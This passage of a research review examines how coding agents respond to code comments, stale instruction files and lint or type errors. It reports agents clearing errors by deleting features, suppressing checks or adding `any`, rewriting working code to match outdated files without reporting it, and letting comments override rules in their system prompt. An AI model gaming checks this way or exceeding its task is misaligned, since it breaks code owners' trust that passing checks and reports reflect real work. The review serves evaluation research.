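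Ouatiti and colleagues can't tell whether the agents saw the instruction files. Their way of counting compliance is also a problem, because a standing rule such as "log all errors" may not apply to a change that handles no errors. The results are still a reason not to assume that agents will follow a written instruction, but the 67% figure doesn't measure how often agents ignore in-code markers, since none of the instructions was a comment beside the code it governed. The paper covers pull requests by several agent products and doesn't break compliance down by model.

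Written rules did far better under controlled conditions. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to add a function to a small web application whose existing code all followed one convention, such as returning identifiers as numbers. Without guidance, the agents never used the opposite convention in 60 trials. When the task included a code example of the opposite convention, they used it successfully in 38 of 60 trials. When the task included a written rule that explicitly took priority over the existing code, they did so in 59 of 60. In four open-source repositories, putting such a rule in an instruction file that the harness loads raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

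Zhu and colleagues made sure that the rule applied to the task and that the agent received it. The logging study could guarantee neither, which probably explains much of the gap. An intent annotation falls between these cases because it applies to a specific line, but the model receives it as part of a file, with nothing to indicate that it should be treated as an instruction.

Zhu and colleagues also found that agents follow existing code style even when they would default to a different one. The full study used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. Given no relevant examples, all four preferred the same option in each of six choices, such as numeric over text identifiers. When every existing function used the other option, they followed it in 359 of 360 trials. This is reassuring for code that looks unusual to a model, but the prompt told the agents to follow existing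 conventions, and they were adding code rather than deciding whether to leave old code alone.

In these trials, agents followed an unusual convention 96% of the time when it appeared in all three files for the part of the application they were extending, but only 4% of the time when it appeared in the files for a neighbouring part. If markers work similarly, a comment in one module will do little to protect related code in another.

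*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an out-of-date AGENTS.md in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. In one project, it replaced the `Column` enumeration with text constants because the file specified them. The project's original tests, which imported `Column`, then failed. The original tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this experiment.

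After the researchers added one sentence favouring the existing code, Codex CLI stopped these rewrites too. The share of design choices that matched the code rose from 0.8% to 88.3% for Codex CLI and from 7.5% to 94.4% for Claude Code. Both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs with the added sentence. This is encouraging because reporting conflicts is part of respecting an annotation, but these conflicts were between an instruction file and unmarked code. A "do not change" comment on `Column` might have prevented the rewrite, or Codex CLI might have deleted the comment along with the enumeration.

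### Do agents look where the markers are?

Gao and Chen (2026) studied how agents found, read and wrote documentation in 557 real coding sessions, but their paper, *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, has no data on whether agents read intent annotations. They identified documentation by file path, so their method could not detect when agents read comments and docstrings inside source files. Of the 3,033 interactions they recorded, 60.5% involved instruction files and the agents' own working notes, while 1.3% involved reference pages for programming interfaces.

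Some of Gao and Chen's other figures still favour putting an explanation in the code. After a failed test, build or command, the agents' first move was to read code in 631 of 2,034 cases and documentation in 109. An agent that hits a failure is therefore more likely to open the file containing a marker than a separate document explaining it. Gao and Chen also never observed an agent following a link from one document to another. They didn't look at links from comments to documents, but a comment like `# see docs/timeouts.md` seems a risky substitute for a sentence giving the reason.

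After a failure, agents consulted the user first in only 9 of the 2,034 cases. A conflict with a marker differs from a failed command, but anyone relying on agents to ask before changing marked code should test whether they do.

### What users report

User reports can show that a failure happens but not how often, because people post when an agent has damaged something and seldom post when it has left a comment alone.

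The clearest report is a forum post by a Cursor user who asked whether a comment existed that would put code off-limits. The user had the problem that "do not change" comments are meant to solve, but the post doesn't show an agent ignoring one. The incidents behind the draft on comment markers for AI-era codebases are even weaker evidence, since agents may not have caused them.

### A test that would answer the question

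A direct test could start with the Pillow example. Researchers would give agents the same repository and the same task, such as "tidy the imports in this package", with one line differing between versions:

```python
# Version A: no marker
import SpamImagePlugin

# Version B: bare marker
import SpamImagePlugin  # noqa: F401

# Version C: marker with a reason
import SpamImagePlugin  # noqa: F401  # registers the .spam handler
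```

The labels above each line are for the reader and wouldn't appear in the repositories. After each run, a hidden test would try to open a `.spam` file, and a script would check for the marker. The repository's visible tests mustn't open a `.spam` file, or the agent would learn of its mistake from a failing test.

| `.spam` file opens? | Marker still there? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Behaviour and marker kept |
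| Yes | No | Marker lost, behaviour kept |
| No | Yes | Behaviour changed under an intact marker |
| No | No | Both lost |

Someone would also have to read the agent's final message to see whether it reported the change. The script should look for the original marker rather than count comments, because GPT-5.1 deleted comments and wrote new ones in the same refactoring. Version A has no marker, so only the hidden test result can be compared across all three versions.

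Suppression comments complicate the comparison because they also affect the linter. In version A, Ruff reports the import as unused, and its automatic fix deletes it. If agents keep the line more often in version B, that may be because the comment silenced Ruff rather than because the agents understood it. Repeating the experiment with F401 turned off in Ruff's configuration would separate these two effects. Researchers could likewise test `[[fallthrough]]` with and without GCC's warning. A "do not change" comment needs no such control because no tool reads it.

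The number of runs depends on how often agents change the code. Suppose they break the import in 20% of runs without a marker and in 10% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85} + 0.84\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9}\right)^2}{(0.2 - 0.1)^2} \approx 199$$

independent runs. Here 0.15 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Three versions therefore need about 600 runs for each combination of model and harness. Testing all three pairs of versions with a standard correction for multiple comparisons raises the number to about 266 runs per version, or 800 in total.

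Smaller differences need many more runs:

| Change rates to tell apart | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 82 |
| 20% and 10% | 199 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 906 |

If a bare marker cuts the rate at which agents change the marked code from 20% to 10%, and adding a reason cuts it to 5%, detecting the reason's effect takes more than twice as many runs as detecting the marker's. Both effects are easier to detect on tasks where agents would often change the code if it were unmarked. A base rate of 20% seems attainable, since agents in FixedBench made unneeded edits in 35% to 65% of tasks.

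Two hundred runs of one task would show only how agents handle that import, which isn't enough for a general conclusion. Twenty tasks with ten runs each would be more informative. Runs of the same task tend to resemble each other, so they would give less precision than 200 fully independent runs, but comparing the versions within each task recovers some of it. This scale is realistic, since Trivedi and Schmitt ran 660 trials for their main comparison and Zhu and colleagues ran 5,625.

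Trivedi and Schmitt's rules for designing tasks would also be useful here. They chose tasks that led the agent through the code that differed between versions, and their prompts never named the files to edit. They also included some tasks where the two versions were identical, to check that the method didn't find differences where none existed. A marker experiment should add tasks that require changing the marked line, such as dropping support for `.spam` files, because otherwise an agent that refused to touch any line with a comment would get a perfect score.

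## Does a stated reason sway an agent, and what happens when the reason is wrong?

A stated reason lets a reader check whether a marker still applies. An agent that finds `# noqa: F401  # registers the .spam handler` beside the Pillow import can open `SpamImagePlugin.py` and look for the registration calls. If somebody has since moved them to another module, the agent can remove the import.

But a reason can be false or out of date, and an agent that accepts it may keep dead code or change working code to match it. The evidence on both sides comes from six related experiments. None of them attached a reason to a deliberate line of code and counted how often agents left the line alone, so they don't show how often agents respect intent annotations.

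### Pruning rules with and without their reasons

The closest experiment, *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, is about instruction files. Programmers readily add rules to these files but seldom delete them one at a time. The paper's explanation is that a rule is hard to delete safely once everybody has forgotten why it is there. Removing a rule and seeing no harm doesn't prove it was useless, because another rule may cover the same need, and the harm may appear only when both are gone. A complete check of a file with ten rules would have to try all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. If the reason for a rule is recorded, programmers only have to check whether the problem that prompted it still exists. But few people record reasons; only 0.9% of 247,694 instructions in public repositories contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that".

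The test on real repositories used 11 instruction files, each from just before somebody cut it down drastically:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 read the repository's history up to that point and wrote a comment on every rule, covering why it existed, what had happened since, and what a maintainer should do next.
2. Claude Sonnet 5 pruned each file twice, once with these comments and once without.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 37 tasks, based on later commits, under each version of the file. It never saw the comments.
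4. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged what share of the applicable rules each response satisfied, using the rules in the repository's own shortened file.

| Version of the file | Average number of rules | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Before any cuts | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| The repository's own shortened file | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

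With the comments, Sonnet 5 deleted 17.1% of a file, compared with 6.0% without them, and Haiku 4.5 then satisfied 6.6 percentage points more of the rules. So the comments seem to have led Sonnet 5 to delete more and to choose better what to delete.

The experiment is small, with one pruning run per file and condition, and a model reconstructed the comments long after people had written the rules. Each comment also included advice on what to do next, so Sonnet 5 had recommendations from a stronger model as well as reasons. Some of the improvement may come from that advice rather than the reasons.

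Other differences also make it uncertain whether the result applies to source code. Sonnet 5 only had to decide which rules to keep, whereas an agent usually meets an intent annotation while doing something else. Some annotations are also easier to check than others. An agent can delete the Pillow import, try to open a `.spam` file, and find out in seconds whether the import was needed, so a reason there mostly saves it from working out what to try. A reason should matter more beside `TIMEOUT = 37`, where a bad change might cause no failure until the program is running behind the real load balancer.

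People usually explain deliberate code to stop others from deleting it, but in this experiment the explanations led to more deletion. The extra deletion is useful if half the markers in a codebase are stale, as Hu and colleagues found for Pylint suppressions. But the experiment doesn't show that a reason would stop a hasty agent from deleting a line that is still needed.

### What the comment has to contain

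The same paper also reports a controlled experiment that gives more evidence about what a useful reason contains. Haiku 4.5 maintained a list of writing instructions for a second copy of itself, whose responses had to meet hidden requirements such as using no commas. After each round it received only a vague complaint, such as that the punctuation broke a rule, and could add or delete instructions. After 51 rounds, the lists were 211.3% longer than the reference lists when they had no comments, and 1.4% longer when they did. The responses met 44.0% of the requirements in both cases.

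Those comments followed a strict form. Each one recorded a guess about the hidden requirement, the evidence for it, the complaint that prompted it, any guesses already ruled out, and the observation that would prove the current guess wrong. In a shorter version of the experiment, *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* replaced this form with a free-form narrative:

| Comments available to Haiku 4.5 | Length compared with the reference list |
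|---|---|
| None | +84.1% |
| Free-form narrative | +83.6% |
| Structured, with evidence and a way to refute it | −6.0% |

The free-form comments had almost no effect. This comparison comes from a single run of 64 tasks with wide margins of error, but the gap between free-form and structured comments is large enough to stand out despite them. Removing any one field from the form made no clear difference, so it's unclear from this experiment which field matters most.

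Irrelevant comments did some harm. When Haiku 4.5 read comments from unrelated tasks instead of its own, its final instruction lists were about as short, but the responses met 5.1 points fewer requirements. Apparently, any comment that looked like a reason encouraged deletion, but only relevant comments helped Haiku 4.5 delete the right instructions.

Comments may not help every agent that reads them. Source comments reach whichever agent opens the file, so the researchers also showed the comments to the copy of Haiku 4.5 that wrote the responses. The lists got longer, but the responses met no more of the requirements.

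### Agents that follow an outdated file

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* demonstrates the opposite risk most clearly. The researchers built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention, such as `print`, and all the existing code used another, such as `logging`. They then asked Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol to add a new feature, without mentioning conventions.

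The agents followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the existing code in only 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices in those runs. One of its replies listed existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as though the code, rather than the file, needed correcting. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in 2 of 80 replies, even though it rewrote working code in 20 of those runs.

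The researchers added one sentence to the user's own instruction file to give existing code precedence over documentation. This stopped those rewrites and raised the share of choices that followed the code to 91.4%.

The paper attributes the original behaviour to how the harness delivers each source. An instruction file reaches the model as an instruction, while code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take over the agent. The result with the added sentence fits this explanation, but the experiment didn't test the same outdated statement in a code comment, so the agents may instead prefer any explicit rule to a pattern they have to infer from code.

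If the cause is how the text reaches the agent, an outdated comment should mislead an agent less often than an outdated AGENTS.md, since the comment also arrives as tool output. For the same reason, an agent would be less likely to follow a correct "do not change" comment.

The added sentence is also ambiguous for comments, which are both documentation and part of the existing code. Suppose the comment "Keep TIMEOUT below 60, the load balancer's idle limit" sits above a line that now reads `TIMEOUT = 90`. An agent told to prefer code over documentation might treat 90 as correct and delete the comment without checking the load balancer's settings, which would show which of the two is wrong.

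### Comments that misdescribe the code

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether false comments make models misread programs. The models were given short Python programs and asked to predict each one's output without running it. The main comparison covered 17 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which was working as an agent.

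Some of the added comments were generic descriptions that contradicted the code, and others were plausible but wrong hints about what the program would do. When the models had to answer immediately, the descriptions reduced their accuracy by an average of 24.1% relative to the original level, and the hints reduced it by 19.7%. When the models reasoned step by step, these losses fell to 14.9% and about 6%.

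The improvement may be larger on hints because working through a program produces a result that the model can compare with the hint, while a vague false description offers less to compare. But reasoning didn't always help. On the more realistic of the two sets of programs, wrong hints lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by only 0.6 points but lowered o3-mini's by 28.4 points at its high reasoning setting, even though both models reasoned for much longer than usual.

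Lam and colleagues also told three of the models to ignore the comments. This barely changed the models' immediate answers. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned step by step, the instruction raised its accuracy on programs with false descriptions from 70.2% to 82.1%, still short of the 92.1% it reached without the descriptions. These models are now old, and an agent today that runs the program before editing doesn't have to predict its output.

 

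A comment can also be wrong because it describes what the code does instead of what it should do. Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, using Java methods with known bugs. They had GPT-3.5 write the comments and trained two small models, CodeT5+ and DeepSeek-Coder, to repair the methods.

Without comments, CodeT5+ repaired 2.78% of methods exactly as the developers had done. The share rose to 9.80% with comments that GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing the corrected method, but fell slightly, to 2.67%, with comments it wrote after seeing only the buggy method. The 9.80% probably overstates how much comments help in general, because a description of the corrected code can reveal part of the fix. Still, the comparison shows that a comment helps little if it only restates the code beneath it.

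In one repair attempt, GPT-3.5's comment included the misleading detail that the method catches exceptions "to set in the event", and the model produced a wrong fix. After Vitale and colleagues deleted that detail, the model fixed the bug.

These were small models making a single attempt, so the rates don't carry over to coding agents, but the problem with the source of the comments does. An agent that finds `TIMEOUT = 37` and adds "deliberately set to 37 seconds" has learned nothing about why that value was chosen, yet the next agent may take the comment as confirmation that it was intentional. The same doubt applies to the reasons agents write for their own suppressions.

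### Verdicts and credentials

Calling code "intentional" is a verdict on it. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much similar verdicts affect a model that is supposed to judge the code for itself. The researchers asked eight models whether pieces of code had security flaws, keeping the code the same and changing the text around it. In one comparison, they told the models that an earlier automated analysis had marked the code either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE".

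The table shows the effect of changing that word from "SAFE" to "VULNERABLE" for 435 flawed C and C++ samples and 435 sound counterparts. A positive number means the model reported more of the code as flawed.

| Model | Flawed code reported | Sound code wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +40.9 points | +44.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +27.7 | +24.4 |
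| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25.4 | +20.3 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | +9.2 | +9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9.4 | −13.5 |

The two columns rise and fall together. After reading that the code was vulnerable, Sonnet 4.6 caught many more real flaws but also raised many more false alarms, so the earlier verdict made it flag more code without making it better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3 went against the verdict. Mistral did so only with this wording, and followed the verdict when the prompt said whether the code had passed its pre-merge checks.

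Claims about who wrote the code had less predictable effects. Most of the models reported fewer flaws when code was attributed to a principal security engineer than when the same code was attributed to a new junior developer, but GPT 5.2 reported more. A comment such as "approved by the security team" could therefore lead some models to report fewer flaws and others to report more.

Shahriar and colleagues put all this text in the prompt, where it may influence an agent more than a comment in a file would. They also cite earlier work in which recent models resisted deceptive comments inside code. Their own result is still a reason for caution about markers that give only a conclusion, such as "SAFE" or "intentional", because an agent can check them only by examining the code from scratch.

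### When comments argue against an agent's instructions

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* that a code comment can sometimes override a rule in the system prompt, so models don't always rank tool output below instructions. They ran GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 in OpenCode, which adds the contents of AGENTS.md to the system prompt. The file contained a rule favouring one value over another, such as convenience over security. Each run had 12 tasks, and in some runs comments in the codebase argued for breaking the rule.

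The effect of the comments depended on the value they appealed to. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke rules much more often when comments argued for security or privacy than when comments argued against them. GPT-5 mini yielded most to the comments. In one set of runs, it obeyed the rule at first but was breaking it every time by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke a rule unless comments urged it to. Grok Code Fast 1 showed a different pattern from the other two, with its clearest shift away from privacy.

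This seems to conflict with the stale-file experiment, in which agents followed the instruction file despite what they read in the code. The two experiments used different models, but the results probably also differ because of what the agents read. The code in the stale-file projects merely used a different convention, while the comments in the experiment by Saebo and colleagues gave arguments, often ones that matched values the models had probably learned in training.

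A comment saying that a redundant-looking check protects customer data may therefore influence an agent more than one saying that an odd import order keeps code reviews short, even if both are true. A false security claim could be just as effective at persuading an agent to keep a useless line. These are guesses about intent annotations, since each condition had only ten runs and every pair of values in the experiment involved security or privacy.

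### "Do not touch" or a fact to check

Here are two ways to explain the Pillow import, where `test_formats` is a test that opens a `.spam` file:

```python
import SpamImagePlugin  # noqa: F401  # intentional, do not touch

import SpamImagePlugin  # noqa: F401  # registers the .spam handler; see test_formats
```

What an agent can do with each comment depends on what has happened since somebody wrote it:

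| Situation | "intentional, do not touch" | "registers the .spam handler; see test_formats" |
|---|---|---|
| The import is still needed | Obey, or investigate from scratch | Remove the import in a scratch copy, run the test and see it fail |
| The registration calls have moved to another module | Probably keep a dead import | Find no registration calls in the plugin and delete the import |
| The user wants to drop `.spam` support | Stop, or break the instruction | Recognize that the import belongs to the feature being dropped |
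| The comment was never true | No quick way to find out | Find out by opening one file |

The checkable comment is better in every row if the agent does the check, but the blunt version might be safer for an agent that doesn't. The agents followed the outdated instruction files even when a line gave no reason, such as "Report warnings and status messages with print()". Agents evidently don't need a reason to obey a command, at least in an instruction file, but a reason is useful for deciding when to stop obeying it.

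The experiments give some support to stating reasons that can be checked. Haiku 4.5 pruned its lists well when the comments included evidence and a way to refute them, but no better than usual when the comments were free-form. In *CodeCrash*, step-by-step reasoning helped models more against specific false hints than against general false descriptions. But o3-mini did far worse with the specific hints, so a precise but false reason can still badly mislead a model.

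The reference to `test_formats` shouldn't replace the explanation, because somebody may rename the test and an agent may never open it.

A checkable reason can also be true but no longer justify the line. Pillow now supports AVIF itself, so the old AVIF import is redundant. The comment "registers the AVIF handler" would still be accurate, and an agent that checked it would keep the line. "Needed until Pillow can open AVIF files itself" is about as short and gives the condition for deleting the line.

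## Do agents use suppressions to silence checks they were meant to satisfy?

A suppression can mislead readers from the start if an agent added it only to get a check to pass. Two experiments tested how agents clear reported errors and rule violations. In both, the agents often did so by damaging the program, but neither experiment counted suppression comments. A study of TypeScript pull requests offers related evidence on how often agents bypass type checks in real projects.

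### One type error, three ways to clear it

Suppose an online shop cancels unpaid orders after a number of minutes that the owner can set:

```ts
scheduleCancel(order, settings.get("cancelAfter"));
```

`scheduleCancel` expects a number, but `settings.get` returns text, or `undefined` if the owner never chose a value, so TypeScript reports an error. A user tells an agent to make the type check pass. The agent could repair the code, using the shop's documented default of 30 minutes:

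```ts
const minutes = Number(settings.get("cancelAfter") ?? "30");
scheduleCancel(order, minutes);
```

It could suppress the error:

```ts
// @ts-expect-error
scheduleCancel(order, settings.get("cancelAfter"));
```

It could also delete the call. TypeScript reports no errors in any of the three versions, and the harness sends the agent the same clean result.

| Edit | Type check | Owner chose 45 minutes | Owner chose nothing |
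|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Passes | Cancels after 45 minutes | Cancels after 30 minutes |
| Suppress | Passes | Cancels after 45 minutes | Cancels at once |
| Delete | Passes | Never cancels | Never cancels |

The suppressed version fails only when the setting is missing, so a test that sets a value won't catch the bug. `scheduleCancel` multiplies the minutes by 60,000 to get milliseconds, which converts the text "45" to a number. If the setting is missing, it multiplies `undefined` and gets `NaN` ("not a number"), and a JavaScript timer with that delay fires almost immediately.

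The repair takes the most work because the agent has to find the default, while the suppression requires no knowledge of the shop. The Java suppressions that covered real problems show that human programmers take the same shortcut.

An agent can also write `settings.get("cancelAfter") as any`. TypeScript's `any` type turns off most checks on a value. The program behaves the same as with the comment, but TypeScript won't report the `any` when it becomes unnecessary, and a search for suppression comments won't find it.

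### More errors cleared, more tests broken

In *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors*, Karimipour, Joos and colleagues (2025) gave an agent 1,119 errors from NullAway, a checker that warns when a Java program might use a null (missing) value. The errors came from 12 open-source projects and remained after another tool had added all the type annotations it could. The agent was mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source harness, running GPT-5.1 without reasoning. It could search the project, edit any file, and rerun the build and NullAway.

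Karimipour and colleagues compared it with a single prompt per error and with their own system, NullRepair, which takes the same model through a fixed series of decisions. They then ran the projects' 15,003 unit tests.

| Method | Errors cleared | Failing tests |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 78% | 1,233 |
| One prompt per error | 72% | 2,822 |
| NullRepair | 63% | 35 |

The agent cleared the most errors, but its edits caused 1,233 test failures across eight of the 12 projects. That total is a poor measure of how many edits were bad, because one mistake can break hundreds of tests and three projects account for 1,180 of the failures.

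One edit satisfied the checker but broke the program. A method called `getChannel` searched for a communication channel and returned null if there was none. NullAway flagged the null, so the agent made the method throw an exception instead. But another method created a new channel only when `getChannel` returned null, so after the edit every attempt to create one crashed. The single-prompt approach produced the same mistake.

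Counting suppression comments would miss this edit because it contains none, and the edit makes the code look more careful than before. Karimipour and colleagues also describe invented default values, such as marking a task as "scheduled" when a missing status had meant that nobody had set one yet.

Showing a model the linter's warnings may do similar harm. *LintEval* (2026) tested how well models, including the small Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, refactor files that contain lint warnings. Removing the warnings from the prompt raised the test pass rate by 4.9 to 27.1 percentage points, but models that had benefited from the warnings then cleared fewer of them. Some of the gain probably comes from models making fewer edits when they don't know what to fix, so the experiment doesn't show that the models were trying to silence the linter.

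### `any` in TypeScript pull requests

In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026) started with pull requests from real projects in the public AIDev dataset, 33,596 by agents and 5,080 by people. To find those that changed types, they filtered with text patterns and then with GPT-4o, which left 545 by agents and 269 by people. The agents were Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. The paper doesn't break the results down by underlying model.

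Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. The paper describes agents as nine times "more likely" to add it, but the ninefold difference is between averages, and a minority of pull requests may account for most of it. The effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation) is 0.32, so the standard deviation must be about (2.16 − 0.24)/0.32 = 6 uses per pull request. With a spread that wide, most agent pull requests probably added few or none.

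Cursor added 2.46 uses of `any` for each one it removed, and Codex added 2.34, while Copilot removed more than it added.

Two other constructs that bypass type checks were also more common in agents' pull requests than in people's. A type assertion such as `value as Order` makes TypeScript treat a value as an `Order` without proof, and a non-null assertion, written `value!`, makes it assume that the value isn't missing. Lee and colleagues chart these separately, but their averages combine them with legitimate advanced features. Agents averaged between 5.50 and 6.74 different features per pull request, and people averaged 2.66. These averages alone don't show how much of the gap comes from bypassing checks.

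The comparison with people leaves out several things that could explain part of the difference:

- **Size.** The counts are per pull request, not per line. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with an agent's help are larger, and a larger change has more places for an `any`.
- **Task and project.** Converting old JavaScript to TypeScript usually needs more uses of `any` than adding a field to well-typed code. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that agents and people may have had different tasks.
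- **Instructions.** The study didn't examine whether users had asked for strict types.
- **Selection.** The filters kept 1.6% of the agents' pull requests and 5.3% of the people's, so the two samples may represent different kinds of work.

The study also didn't check whether agents had hit a type error before adding each `any`. Its conclusion that agents "prioritize compilation success" over sound types is plausible, but an agent might also write `any` in new code out of habit.

 

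The acceptance rates are even harder to interpret. Projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the humans', which is the 1.8-fold difference in the paper's abstract. But they rejected 42.6% of the agents' and only 2.6% of the humans', leaving 11.6% and 72.1% undecided. Among pull requests with a decision, projects accepted about 52% from agents and 91% from humans. The agents' higher overall acceptance rate therefore seems to come mostly from undecided human pull requests, so it's weak evidence that reviewers overlook `any`.

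A search of research papers found no counts of `# noqa`, `eslint-disable` or `@ts-ignore` comments in agents' commits. The closest result comes from *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), which compared warnings before and after agents' changes. Some warnings disappeared because the agent repaired the code, for example by replacing an unsafe way of storing data, and others because it moved or removed the flagged code or suppressed the warning. A drop in warnings doesn't show which of these happened.

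### Deleting the feature instead of repairing it

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) measured how often agents clear a problem by deleting the code that contains it. Wynter is affiliated with CodeAssure Labs, which sells the checker used in the experiment. The outcome of every run is public, but the agents' edits are available only under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't easily check the scoring.

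The experiment used 30 pull requests, each adding a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of them and left the other five correct. Most of the defects broke a project rule that isn't obvious from the code, such as which part of a program may import from which.

Claude Code ran with Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, five times per pull request under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent worked alone and had to review the pull request and fix any problems the pull request introduced. In the second, it received the checker's findings, with the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. The third added a deletion check, which reported when the agent had removed a file that the pull request had added. Agents that still had findings after their first attempt got a second attempt.

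Each cell gives the number of runs, out of 125, in which the agent removed the feature, followed by the share of runs with a real repair. A repair had to compile and keep the feature.

| Model | Alone | Findings | Findings and deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 removed, 26% repaired | 19 removed, 54% repaired | 7 removed, 69% repaired |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 removed, 46% repaired | 29 removed, 70% repaired | 2 removed, 90% repaired |
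| Fable 5.1 | 44 removed, 45% repaired | 17 removed, 85% repaired | 0 removed, 93% repaired |

The largest model, Fable 5.1, deleted features most often when working alone. If the score had counted only whether the defect was gone, Fable would have succeeded in 80% of its runs and Sonnet 5.5 in 72%, even though Sonnet made slightly more real repairs.

Telling the agents exactly what to fix didn't stop them from deleting features. Sonnet removed almost as many features with the findings as without them, and Haiku removed more. The deletion check reduced deletions, although its effect on Fable's rate of real repairs was too small to be statistically significant. With the check on, Fable kept the files, but nine of its rewrites didn't compile. The agents had no compiler, which may explain some of those failures.

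Agents could also remove behaviour without triggering the deletion check. In two Python pull requests, a validator (code that tests whether incoming data is acceptable) needed a forbidden import. Across all the experiments, 21 apparent repairs deleted the validator but kept its file. Eight of these came from runs with the deletion check on, which missed them because it detects only missing or empty files.

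The checker's omissions affected the agents too. In one pull request, four calls to a function were broken, but the checker reported only one. Haiku fixed the problem in all five runs without the checker's findings. When it was given the findings, it fixed only the reported call in four of five runs.

Deletion is sometimes a reasonable response to a bad pull request, and the agents had no one to ask during these runs. Wynter scored only the final code, so the results don't show how often agents explained a deletion.

 

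Five of the pull requests were correct, but agents working alone usually changed them anyway. Haiku edited the code in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet in all 25. Fable edited it in 20 and deleted the feature in the other five. These rates are higher than most FixedBench results, perhaps because the instruction to review the change and fix any problems implies that there are some.

With the checker, the agents left the correct code alone in all 75 runs. But they were told to fix the reported findings, and there were none, so the comparison doesn't show that using the checker would keep an agent with a broader task from editing correct code. When comments from GitHub Copilot's code review replaced the checker's findings, Haiku and Sonnet each edited correct code in 12 of 15 runs.

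### When a suppression is the right answer

Some warnings are wrong, and "fixing" them breaks the program. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) gives an example from a Java game server. The linter SonarQube reported the private field `enchantName` as unused, and its documentation advised removing it. But the Lombok library generates code from the field at compile time, and other code depends on the result. Like the Pillow import, the field looks unused only because the tool doesn't account for what happens later.

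CodeCureAgent, an agent system built to handle SonarQube warnings, classifies each one before it edits anything. First, a classification agent reads the rule's documentation and searches the code. It has to answer three questions:

1. Does the rule really apply here?
2. Might the developer have broken it on purpose?
3. Would a repair break something?

After the verdict, a repair agent fixes the code if the warning is valid or suppresses the warning if it isn't. The harness accepts the change only if the project builds, the warning disappears, no new warnings appear, and the tests pass.

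Joos and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4.1 mini on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects. It classified 696 as valid and 304 as false, and 968 of its changes passed the automatic checks. They then examined 291 cases by hand and found that the classification was right in 267 (91.8%) and the whole process gave a correct result in 251 (86.3%).

The suppressions were less reliable than the overall figure suggests. In the sample, 19 of the 100 warnings that CodeCureAgent had called false were valid. Yet of all 304 suppressions, 303 passed the automatic checks. A suppression comment doesn't change what the program does, so the build and the tests can't show that it hides a real problem, and the linter no longer reports that problem. The only protection against a wrong suppression is the agent's earlier judgement of whether the warning is false.

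The hand-checked sample contained one warning for each of 291 rules, so rare rules counted as much as common ones, and the 19% error rate isn't an estimate for everyday warnings. A single researcher did most of the checking. In 11 of the 24 misclassified cases, including both kinds of error, the model's classification contradicted information it already had. A newer model might do better.

NullRepair also judges errors before suppressing them, but it first tries a few standard rewrites that prevent the crash whether or not the error is real. If none applies, it prompts the model to determine whether the value can be null at that point. The model can request more code before answering. If the model classifies the error as false, NullRepair wraps the value in `castToNonnull(...)`, which makes NullAway treat that one expression as safe.

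Karimipour and colleagues checked these judgements on 75 errors. NullRepair correctly classified 33 of 42 false errors and 27 of 33 real ones. Of the 39 errors it classified as false, six (15%) were real. In a blind comparison of patches for the same 75 errors, the researchers preferred NullRepair's patch over both alternatives in 28 cases, 21 of them because it correctly suppressed a false error. The researchers' first ratings often differed, though, and all of the raters had co-written the paper.

 

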